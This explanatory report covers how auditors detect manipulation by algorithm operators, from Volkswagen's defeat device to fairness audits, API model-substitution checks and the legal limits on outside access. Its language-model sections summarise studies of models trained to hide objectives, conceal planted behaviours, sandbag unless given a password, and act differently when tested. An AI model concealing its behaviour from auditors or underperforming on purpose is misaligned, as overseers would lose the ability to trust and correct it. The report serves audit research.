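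| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | about 0.5 times the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | about 0.4 times the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | no laboratory test in this study | at or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on hills |

The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The road tests began with warm engines, while the laboratory cycle included a cold start, so the extra pollution that cold engines usually produce can't explain the difference.

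The study still did not prove that anyone had cheated. The BMW also exceeded the limit on hills, and the Passat met it on flat roads at a steady 120 km/h. The engineers suggested a technical reason for some of the Jetta's emissions and said their conclusions applied only to the three cars. Automotive Fleet reports that Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014. The company admitted to using the software in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

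The affected cars had been on sale since 2008, as Associated Press' *EPA says VW intentionally violates clean air standards* (2015) reports. The study revealed the discrepancy about six years later, and regulators publicly accused the company after about seven. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

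The software had a hidden exception that covered every official laboratory test, so running more of them would have given the same misleading result. The road tests worked because they measured the same cars in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test.

### What a manipulation-proof audit guarantees

An operator can mislead an auditor by giving false answers during the audit, as Volkswagen did with its cars, or by answering honestly and changing the system afterwards. In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Yan and Zhang look for audits that withstand the second tactic.

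Suppose the auditor has asked about a set of cases S. The operator can later switch to another policy, but it must still give the same answers on S, because the auditor can ask again. Let V be the set of policies that the operator could be using and that match all the audit answers, and let μ(π) be the demographic parity gap of policy π. The audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if the auditor's estimate μ̂ satisfies

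|μ(π) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every π in V.

This guarantee can require few queries. If the auditor knows that a lender uses a single cut-off score, bisection finds it in at most ten queries. Once the lender has refused a score of 619 and approved 620, it can't switch to another cut-off without contradicting those answers.

A manipulation-proof audit can also require far more queries than an ordinary one. In a version of one of Yan and Zhang's examples, group A has 10,000 possible applicants and the lender refuses everyone in group B. With 24 random queries, an auditor has a 90% chance of estimating the gap between the two groups' approval rates to within 25 percentage points. A manipulation-proof audit needs 5,000 queries, because the lender could later change its decision on anyone in group A whom the auditor had not asked about.

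The table compares the main strategies, leaving out constant factors. M is the number of policies the operator could be using.

| Strategy | Manipulation-proof? | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | no | 1/ε² |
| Random sampling, with enough queries to cover all M policies | yes | ln(M)/ε² |
| Reconstructing a linear rule with d inputs by choosing queries | yes | d × ln(1/ε), if the population is well behaved |

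For a linear rule with ten inputs and a margin of 1 point, the last expression gives about 46 queries, compared with 10,000 for ordinary random sampling. This advantage depends on knowing that the rule is linear. If the lender could use any rule for its 22,040,000 possible applications, ln(M) is about 15 million, and the second expression gives far more queries than there are applications.

Yan and Zhang also describe the best possible strategy that doesn't rely on chance. The number of queries it needs is

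Cost(V) = 0 if the gaps of the policies in V differ by at most 2ε, and otherwise

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V after answer y to query x).

In other words, the auditor picks the query x that leaves the fewest queries still to make if the answer y is the least helpful one. Even approximating that number is computationally infeasible in general, so the researchers designed a practical algorithm that may need more queries. In their experiments, it left the operator less room for change than random sampling or reconstruction with the same number of queries.

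### Why clever queries fail against flexible models

Choosing queries carefully helps only if one answer reveals something about others. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider an operator whose model could give any combination of answers. They prove that the range of gaps still possible after an audit is

(share of group A not asked about) + (share of group B not asked about).

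The formula doesn't depend on which people the auditor chose or what the answers were, so no strategy can leave a narrower range than a random sample with the same number of people from each group. The same is true if the auditor has no idea what kind of model the operator uses, which is usual for an outsider.

If a lender approves 600 of the 1,000 people in group A and 500 of the 1,000 in group B, the gap is 10 percentage points. Before the audit, the gap could have been anything from −100 to +100 points, a range of 200. Asking about 50 people from each group narrows that range to 190 points.

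The size of an honest operator's model doesn't affect how much work an audit takes, but a model's flexibility matters a great deal when the operator might change it. Godinot and colleagues tested 500 configurations of four common types of model, asking about 10% of the people in each dataset. With 22,268 people, linear models left the operator little room for change, while some tree-based models left almost the maximum. In a dataset of only 395 students, even simple models could be hard to constrain.

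#### How much can the operator still change?

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far an operator could widen the gap after an audit. Let N be the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if the operator reversed them. These are the people it refused in the favoured group and those it approved in the other. If the auditor asks about B people and the larger group has s members, the operator can always increase the gap by at least

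(N − B)/s.

In the example, N is 400 + 500 = 900. After the auditor asks about 100 people, the lender could still increase the gap by (900 − 100)/1,000, or 80 points, from 10 to 90. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to ask about all 900.

This assumes that the auditor picks only people whose decisions could widen the gap. With a typical random sample of 50 people from each group, the lender could increase the gap to 95.5 points. Careful selection lowers the largest possible gap but doesn't narrow the range, which runs from −100 to 90 points instead of −94.5 to 95.5, so the two results are consistent.

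These are worst cases. When Verma and colleagues tested logistic regressions and neural networks, the gap grew by less than the formula allows, because those models could not produce every combination of answers. A lender that approved nearly everyone in one group and refused nearly everyone in the other would also lose money, and its customers would probably notice.

Repeating the audit without notice may be a more practical protection against later changes. If the auditor repeated the earlier example's audit of 770 people per group every month with new applicants, it would take 18,480 queries a year. This would detect large changes within weeks, though not prevent them, if the operator did not recognise the audits.

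### Checking answers against known cases

If the operator recognises the audit, it may need to falsify very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) that two false answers out of 400 can hide a 1-point gap between groups of the same size.

One remedy is to include cases whose right answers the auditor already knows. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has a private set of such cases and counts how often the system gets them wrong. An unusually high count suggests the operator has changed some answers to look fair.

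How well this works depends on the cases and on how many honest mistakes the auditor has to allow for. Suppose the auditor has the records of 500 past borrowers from each group, and 80% of group A and 70% of group B repaid their loans. If the lender claims to approve both groups at the same rate, its answers must conflict with at least 50 of the 1,000 records, or 5%. But if even good models get 15% of cases wrong, 50 conflicts are not suspicious. If both groups had repaid at the same rate, equal approval rates would require no conflicts.

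The auditor must also keep the cases secret. The researchers prove that an operator who knows exactly which answers the auditor would find plausible can always give answers that look both fair and honest.

The experiments tested audits of up to 5,000 cases. When the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling in a photo, the gap that an operator could hide fell towards zero as the audit grew. This task is easy, so the auditor could treat even a modest number of mistakes as suspicious. On harder tasks, such as predicting employment from census data, the operator could still hide part of the gap in the largest audits.

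The main difficulty is collecting the private cases. This would be especially hard for loans, because nobody knows whether the people a lender refused would have repaid.

### Hiding the audit among other queries

The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues proposes hiding which answers the auditor will use:

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large set of cases.
2. The operator answers all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so that it can't alter them later.
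3. The auditor looks up the answers to a secret, random subset. A technique called private information retrieval prevents the operator from learning which ones.

The auditor also includes k check queries whose true answers are already known. If the operator falsifies a share f of its answers, and each check query has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

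1 − (1 − qf)ᵏ.

In one test, an operator tried to hide half of a 16.4-point racial gap in predictions based on the COMPAS data. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, the operator had to falsify at least 39 answers. When those cases were hidden among 2,778, the researchers estimated that it would have to falsify 156. With 50 check queries, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%.

The true improvement may be smaller, because the operator needs fewer than 156 false answers. That many would remove the gap completely, and the operator only wanted to halve it. A standard approximation suggests that about 94 false answers would give the operator an 80% chance of passing, which was its target in the test. The chance of detection would then be about 75%.

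The method also works poorly when one group is small. In a dataset of online posts, the smaller group made up 8% of the cases. With 50 check queries in each audit, hiding the audit raised the chance of detection only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

The cryptography is fast, taking between about a millisecond and four seconds per lookup, depending on the size of the database. The larger drawbacks are that the operator has to answer more cases, twice as many in these tests, and that a regulator has to force it to take part. The operator also knows that the whole set belongs to an audit. If the set does not resemble the cases the system normally handles, passing the audit is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary users.

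### Pooling many auditors

An operator may find it harder to recognise an audit if the queries come from many organisations that already hold realistic cases, such as hospitals or employers. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* describes how these organisations could combine their results without sharing private records. Each auditor reports how many people it asked about in each of two groups, and how many in each group got a favourable decision. Adding up these counts gives the same result as one large audit.

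Some auditors might secretly work for the operator. In a test on online comments, the model's true gap was −23 points, but when every auditor reported once, two dishonest auditors alongside 20 honest ones were enough to make the model appear fair.

In the proposed defence, auditors report in rounds and compare each auditor's new figures with its earlier ones. An honest auditor keeps sampling from the same records, so its figures should stay fairly stable. The other auditors give less weight to one whose figures shift more than chance would explain. They don't penalise an auditor for differing from the rest, because an honest auditor with unusual cases might also differ.

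With this defence, clearly unfair models never passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the fairness threshold were the hardest to protect, because a small error could change the verdict. The dishonest auditors in the tests adjusted their figures every round, which is the behaviour the defence is designed to detect. It is less clear how well the defence would work against dishonest auditors who behave differently.

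Pooling takes little computing, but the auditors have to approve one another's membership. The approach offers protection only if the operator can't tell their queries from ordinary ones.

### Comparing the auditor's answers with everyone else's

The most direct remedy is to check what ordinary users receive, as in the Volkswagen road tests. An auditor could submit the same cases to a lender through the official audit and through ordinary accounts, or ask real customers what decisions they received. If the lender's policy is deterministic and nothing else differs, one mismatch proves that the lender treated the audit request differently from the ordinary one.

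Checking a random sample of the audit answers through ordinary accounts works well when the differences are large or common. If 10% of the answers are false, 29 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. If only two out of 400 are false, the auditor has to check 311 for the same chance. At that point, running the entire audit through ordinary accounts would be simpler, if the auditor could manage it. A small sample makes more sense when ordinary queries are hard to make in large numbers, for example because each loan application requires identity documents.

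A comparison can also miss changes that affect everyone. Meta's public Ad Library lets people search the advertisements on its platforms. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted what it found instead of filtering out scams systematically. Ordinary users who ran those searches would presumably have seen the same clean results as the regulators. Searching for terms that Meta could not predict would have been a better test.

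### Deception or an ordinary update?

Companies also change their systems for reasons unrelated to an audit. Godinot and colleagues report that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation on the platform. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention later criticism that the algorithm behaved differently during the study than before it. Neither account establishes that Facebook meant to mislead the researchers, but such a change could make the results unrepresentative whatever its purpose.

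Even a simple update during an audit can lead the auditor to an answer that was never true. Suppose an auditor is using bisection to find the lender's cut-off of 620, and the lender lowers it to 600 just after refusing a score of 609. The lender will approve every score the auditor tests from then on, and the auditor will conclude that the cut-off is 610. Asking about 609 again would reveal the mistake, because the lender would now approve it.

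Repeating early queries can show that a system has changed, but not why. An auditor can check for different treatment by sending the same queries through the audit and through several ordinary accounts at the same time. If all the answers change together, an ordinary update is the most likely explanation. If the audit answers differ from the ordinary accounts' answers more than those differ from each other, the system is probably treating the auditor differently.

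Even when a system treats an auditor differently, its operator may not have intended it to. Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. Establishing intent usually takes an admission, as in Volkswagen's case, or access to internal records.

The guarantee of a manipulation-proof audit doesn't depend on intent, because it covers any change that leaves the audit answers the same. But ordinary updates often change some of those answers. Lowering the cut-off from 620 to 600 reverses the decision on every applicant in the audit who scored between 600 and 619, except in the excluded postcode. The auditor can discover such a change by repeating the same queries, but then has to start a new audit.

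## What outsiders have found out about language models

The lender in the earlier examples has one rule, but a chatbot's policy usually combines several parts that users can't see separately. Training shapes the model's general behavior, such as its tone and what it refuses to do. The company running the chatbot normally adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Filters may block a question or an answer, and a router may send some requests to a cheaper model.

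Leaving filters aside, the probability that message x gets answer y is

π(y | x) = r₁(x) × P₁(y | s, x) + r₂(x) × P₂(y | s, x) + … ,

where s is the system prompt, rₖ(x) is the chance that the router picks model k, and Pₖ gives the probabilities of that model's possible answers. If a shopping assistant never mentions a competitor, the cause could be its training, its system prompt or a filter. The cause affects how long a finding stays true, since a company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but changing a trained habit usually takes more training.

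### Why text is harder to audit than a score

A page of text can give an auditor far more information than a lender's yes or no, but it is hard to know what to look for. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words. The same question rarely gets exactly the same answer twice, so a difference between two answers proves little.

Once the auditor has chosen a yes-or-no property, such as whether an answer flatters the user, the earlier formulas apply. About 9,600 random conversations are enough to estimate how often the property occurs to within 1 percentage point, if someone can label the answers reliably. The formulas don't apply to the open-ended question of whether anything is wrong with a model.

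An auditor can also ask a chatbot what its policy is, which isn't possible with a credit-scoring algorithm. But the same policy produces the reply, and training can make the reply false.

### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a test of whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. Marks and colleagues first taught a model about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that they had only described to it. They also trained it not to reveal the objective of exploiting these flaws when asked.

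Four teams investigated the model. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

The model's odd habits appeared in ordinary answers, but each looked like an isolated quirk. The training data showed what they had in common. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that direct questioning in the 2025 study had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions. Still, one team's failure is weak evidence that queries could never have been enough, since a more skilled or luckier team might have guessed the connection.

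Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. The agent found the objective in 13% of individual runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%.

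If the runs were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 75% of the time. The combined result may have fallen short of this because the runs often made the same mistakes, or because the agent that combined them failed to recognise the right answer. Bricken and colleagues found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning, which fits the human result.

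One agent relies on hundreds of probing conversations. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, though a human had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### Models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, in four models. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit the behaviour, using a simpler method for half and a stricter one for the rest.

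An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that chooses how the model's answers begin | 51.6% |
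| Chat and a tool that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The last three tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Without that model, the same query methods did no better than chat alone. Many public chatbots don't let users control the format this way, so 35.5% is probably a better estimate of what an ordinary user could achieve. A stronger agent might do better, but allowing ten guesses per run also made success easier.

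Success depended heavily on the behaviour. Agents limited to chat identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. Success also depended on how the model was trained. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the simpler training against admitting it. They succeeded only 22.2% of the time with models that had learned it from conversations and received the stricter training, and with those models no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which version best resembles the models auditors will face.

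*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports similar results for the models trained on documents. An agent succeeded 83% to 91% of the time with the paper's tool for changing a model's internal activity, which requires access to the weights, and 42% to 44% of the time without it.

Agents often collected the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour was enthusiasm that increased over a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

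#### Finding an exception

In one of the hidden behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Agents limited to chat rarely found this exception. The tool that has the model write the user's messages exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. This narrowed down which kinds of user an auditor needed to test.

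Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when users already held extreme views that favoured that politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met these conditions, compared with at most 2.5% of those where the user lacked such views and 1% of those about another politician.

They then questioned each model in five ways, collecting 30 answers per method. An auditor who didn't know which politician the model favoured found nothing, even after learning what kind of user triggered the behaviour. An auditor who knew the politician found the behaviour in 0% to 17% of answers, depending on the model and method. Finding nothing in 150 answers implies, by the rule of three, that these prompts exposed the behaviour less than about 2% of the time. This is weak evidence of how often real users would meet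 the behaviour, because the prompts were not a sample of their conversations.

When the auditor, in this case Petri, knew both the politician and the trigger, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But knowing both also led to false positives, with the smallest model giving answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations before it had received any of this training.

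#### When a model hides what it can do

Auditors may also want to know what a model can do, for example whether it could help with a cyberattack. A model that sandbags performs below its true ability when tested. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models, some of which underperformed unless the input contained a password. After 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging, even though they could examine the models' internal activity as well as their outputs.

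The underperforming models had learned to imitate a weaker one. Without the password, an underperforming model could therefore give the same answers as a model that lacked the ability to do the task, and in that case further ordinary queries can't tell them apart.

Auditors do much better when nobody has trained the model to hide anything. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an AI agent caught all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company openly, and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

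#### Questioning a copy

An auditor may learn more from a copy of a model than from the original. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) made copies of 14 AuditBench models by training ordinary models on the originals' answers to everyday requests. When a system prompt encouraged disclosure, about 22% of the originals' answers disclosed their behaviour, compared with up to 65% of the copies' answers when each copy was measured at its best stage of training. An auditor who didn't know the behaviour could identify at least its general topic from three answers 38% of the time with an original and 78% of the time with a copy.

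Copies of a model with no planted behaviour rarely made such admissions, so copying alone did not cause the increase. Explicit examples of the behaviour in the data weren't the main cause either, since removing them made no significant difference. But the increase was much smaller when the copy started from a different base model. Outsiders can't normally get the base model behind a closed system such as Claude or GPT, which limits how useful the method is for black-box audits.

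### What users have discovered in public

Planted behaviours provide a known answer, but they may not resemble what companies actually keep from users. Three public cases give some idea of how quickly outsiders find real secrets:

| System | Released | Outsiders' discovery | Company's confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | within about two days | 15 July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | within a week | early December 2025 |
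| WhatsApp's support chatbot | date of the instructions unknown | 8 October 2026, published on 19 October | by 19 October 2026 |

Users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its view on a controversial subject, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They could see this because the chatbot displayed its searches and some of its reasoning. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and changed the system prompt.

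Users had correctly identified what Grok did, but its answers could not establish whether anyone had intended it. An obvious explanation was that xAI had told Grok to follow Musk, but the company said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for what xAI or Musk had said.

A user named Richard Weiss recovered a long document from Claude about the model's intended character and values. Language models can invent convincing documents. Weiss got similar text on repeated attempts, which made invention less likely but didn't prove that Anthropic had written it. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was based on a real document used in training, and said that recovered versions were mostly faithful but not always accurate. Anthropic published a revised version of the document in January 2026.

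*WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes how Redact, a company that sells data-deletion software, found instructions for an AI in the code of WhatsApp's help pages, not in the chatbot's answers. One instruction was not to recommend a privacy regulator to people who couldn't delete their accounts. Another was not to cite privacy laws once a user had mentioned a lawyer or a lawsuit. WhatsApp's own European privacy policy tells users they can complain to a regulator.

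Redact then checked all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks of text, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026). Most were routine, and a few protected users, such as an instruction not to suggest that anyone enter a false age. WhatsApp told WIRED that the instructions were for its support chatbot and that a bug had put them on the pages.

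Redact had the chatbot's instructions, but nobody outside the company knows whether the chatbot followed them. Grok's users, by contrast, saw the behaviour but didn't know its cause. An auditor could have tested the rule about lawyers by sending many pairs of questions about privacy rights, identical except that one mentioned a lawyer, and counting how often the answers cited the law. The rule about regulators would be harder to spot from answers alone, because a user who gets no advice to contact a regulator has little reason to think that anything is missing.

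The table includes only secrets that someone found, so the short delays for Grok and Claude don't show that secrets in language models usually come out within days. Popular chatbots have many users, which helps expose behaviour that arises in common situations. If people have a million conversations a day, behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 will appear about 100 times a day. But behaviour that requires an unusual combination of circumstances, or looks like an ordinary mistake, could go unnoticed for years.

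### Which model is really answering?

People often buy access to a language model through an intermediary. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers providers that save money by secretly serving a cheaper model than the one they advertise. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of the services tested failed a check of the model's identity.

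Zhang and colleagues' own method, called IRIS, asks for short random strings, such as a series of digits. Language models are bad at producing random numbers, and each has its own biases. IRIS works as follows:

1. Collect random strings from a trusted source of the advertised model and from likely substitutes.
2. Train a classifier to estimate which model wrote a string, using 179 features such as how often each symbol appears.
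3. Send the same request to the suspect service m times.
4. Give each reply y a score, s(y) = −log(estimated probability that y came from the advertised model).
5. Average the m scores, and flag the service if the average is higher than the advertised model would normally produce.

A reply that the classifier gives an 80% chance of being genuine scores 0.22, while one it gives a 10% chance scores 2.3. If the service always uses a substitute, every reply adds evidence, and the chance of a mistake falls exponentially as the number of replies grows. In a test with six models from the Qwen3 family, eight queries were enough to identify the right model 99.8% of the time.

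#### Why partial substitution is harder to detect

A provider might instead send only a share ε of requests to the substitute. Most replies are then genuine, and the average score barely changes. IRIS therefore counts "tells", which are individual replies with unusually high scores. If a share q of the substitute's replies are tells, the chance of seeing at least one in m queries is

1 − (1 − εq)ᵐ.

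Suppose q is 80% and the genuine model almost never produces a tell. Two queries then give at least a 95% chance of detecting full substitution, but if the substitute answers only 5% of requests, the same chance requires 74. In this favourable case, halving the substitute's share of requests roughly doubles the number of queries needed.

Partial substitution is much harder to detect when the genuine model also produces tells. Suppose the genuine model produces them 10% of the time and the substitute 50% of the time. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, eight queries give at least an 80% chance of detecting full substitution. If the substitute answers 5% of requests, the overall rate of tells rises from 10% to 12%, and detecting that takes about 1,500 queries. Halving the substitute's share of requests now roughly quadruples the number of queries needed, as halving the margin of error did for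 an approval rate.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by mixing real replies from 17 commercial and open models. The table shows how many queries the score typically needed to rank a mixed batch as more suspicious than a genuine one 95% of the time.

| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Queries | Average number of substitute replies among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 64 | 3.2 |
| 10% | about 32 | 3.2 |
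| 20% | about 16 | 3.2 |
| 40% | about 8 | 3.2 |

The auditor needed about three replies from the substitute in each case. In a more cautious version meant for real audits, an audit of 80 queries detected a 30% share 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of audits. But these figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models because the models were too similar or not distinctive enough. Some of these pairs were close relatives, and a provider might well choose a cheaper relative as its substitute.

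A positive result doesn't prove that the provider cheated. Zhang and colleagues compared providers selling the same open model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to technical differences, such as quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely.

#### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate legitimate differences from substitution. It requires the weights of the advertised model, which the auditor uses to calculate how surprising each reply is:

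z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

Legitimate changes in settings tend to shift the scores of all replies together, while a substitute model produces individual replies that stand out. The method therefore finds the single temperature (the setting that controls how random replies are) that brings the average z-score closest to zero. It then counts the replies with z-scores above 3 and compares that count with the genuine model's under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

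With 200 requests, the method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits for each of 26 apparently honest services. The table shows how often it detected substitutes that answered 10% of the requests meant for one model, Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short replies, fixed settings | Longer replies, provider's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
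| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same substitute, so who runs a model can matter as much as which model it is. Even when the developer's version of Qwen3.6-27B answered a quarter of requests at default settings, the method detected it only 7% of the time.

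A dishonest provider might also recognise the audit. Requests for random digits are unusual, so a router could send them all to the genuine model. *API-TAIL* uses real users' questions, code and mathematics, which should be harder to single out. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that further training can make a weaker model imitate another model's fingerprint.

Both methods need a genuine version of the model for comparison. For a closed model, the only trusted source may be its developer. If the developer quietly switches models, an auditor can detect the change only by comparing new replies with ones saved earlier.

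## What access outsiders are allowed, and what more access adds

The number of queries an auditor can send often depends less on their price than on what the operator and the law permit. At one cent each, the 38,400 queries needed to measure a gap between two groups to within 1 point would cost $384. But the operator can limit how fast an account sends queries, refuse some of them or close the account. HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, reports that many AI companies block certain requests and can restrict the accounts that outside evaluators need.

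### US law on fake accounts and scraping

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-misuse law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Most platforms' terms of service forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, so researchers feared that a sock puppet audit could be a crime. In 2016, Christian Sandvig, three other researchers and a news publisher sued the government over the law.

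In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), a federal court considered a plan by two researchers, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, to test hiring websites for discrimination using fictitious profiles. The judge concluded that breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer risked prosecution.

The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court ruled 6 to 3 that he had not broken the Act, which covers entering off-limits parts of a computer but not misusing access that someone already has. The ruling makes prosecutors less likely to charge an auditor. However, the court left open in a footnote whether a written policy can put something off limits or whether only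 a technical barrier, such as a password, can do so.

Researchers can still face civil claims. The data company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn, and an appeals court found in 2022 that this probably did not violate the Act. Later that year, another court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by having contractors use false identities. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. hiQ was a business, but auditors use the same techniques.

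X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X wanted to punish the organisation for its speech, and X appealed. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can take up a lot of a small organisation's time and money.

A platform can also stop an audit without going to court. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the advertisements that volunteers saw. Facebook said a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to protect users' privacy. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not rule out good-faith research.

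### Trade secrets in State v. Loomis

Secrecy can also limit people's ability to challenge the scores an algorithm gives them. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that he could not challenge their accuracy because the formula was a trade secret. In State v. Loomis (2016), the state's supreme court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, and that the judge had not relied on the scores alone. But it required that judges receive a warning about the scores' limitations, including that the company does not disclose how it weighs each factor.

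Checking the answers can reveal a wrong input but not an unreasonable weight. Someone able to query the software could work out the weights, but Loomis had only his own results.

### Researchers' rights in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. As Panigutti and colleagues describe, these companies must give independent researchers access to some data, maintain public repositories of advertisements and undergo an independent audit every year. The auditors must get meaningful access to the company's algorithms, including its testing environments.

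Since 29 October 2025, researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can request data that isn't public. A company can object that the request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must propose an alternative. The data could include the inputs behind each decision, which outside analysts of COMPAS lacked. These rights are limited to research on risks to society that the Act covers, and a lender would not be subject to them.

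The European Commission has begun to enforce the rules. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made requesting public data too burdensome for researchers. On 5 December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data and for an inadequate advertising repository.

### Access, queries and computing power

Auditors and companies disagree mainly about whether outsiders should see a model's internal workings. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* tests how much this access adds compared with more queries or more computing power. For each task, the researchers trained a neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and used the probe's size to represent the auditor's computing power.

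| Task | Systems audited | Number of queries | Weights in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap in favourable decisions between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Tell whether an operator gave the answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per classifier | 500 to 100,000 |
| Tell whether a language model's reply is a lie | four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 replies per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

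At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the system's answers. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind each answer. The researchers then added the hidden layers (the intermediate calculations between input and answer) one at a time, starting with the one closest to the answer. They ran every combination of resources 64 times.

#### Fairness gaps

For fairness, more access reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. The small effect of access makes sense because the fairness gap depends on the system's answers, which the auditor already has.

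The benefit of computing power may be specific to this auditing method. An auditor who subtracts one approval rate from the other needs almost no computing. Also, the smallest probes did badly partly because some of their layers had only one or two units to process all the data.

#### Manipulated answers

For the second task, suppose a lender refuses an applicant but tells the auditor "approved", which is its real decision on a similar person. The auditor can't detect the substitution from that answer alone. If the auditor can also see the lender's intermediate calculations, they may not match the application it submitted, because they were made for the other person.

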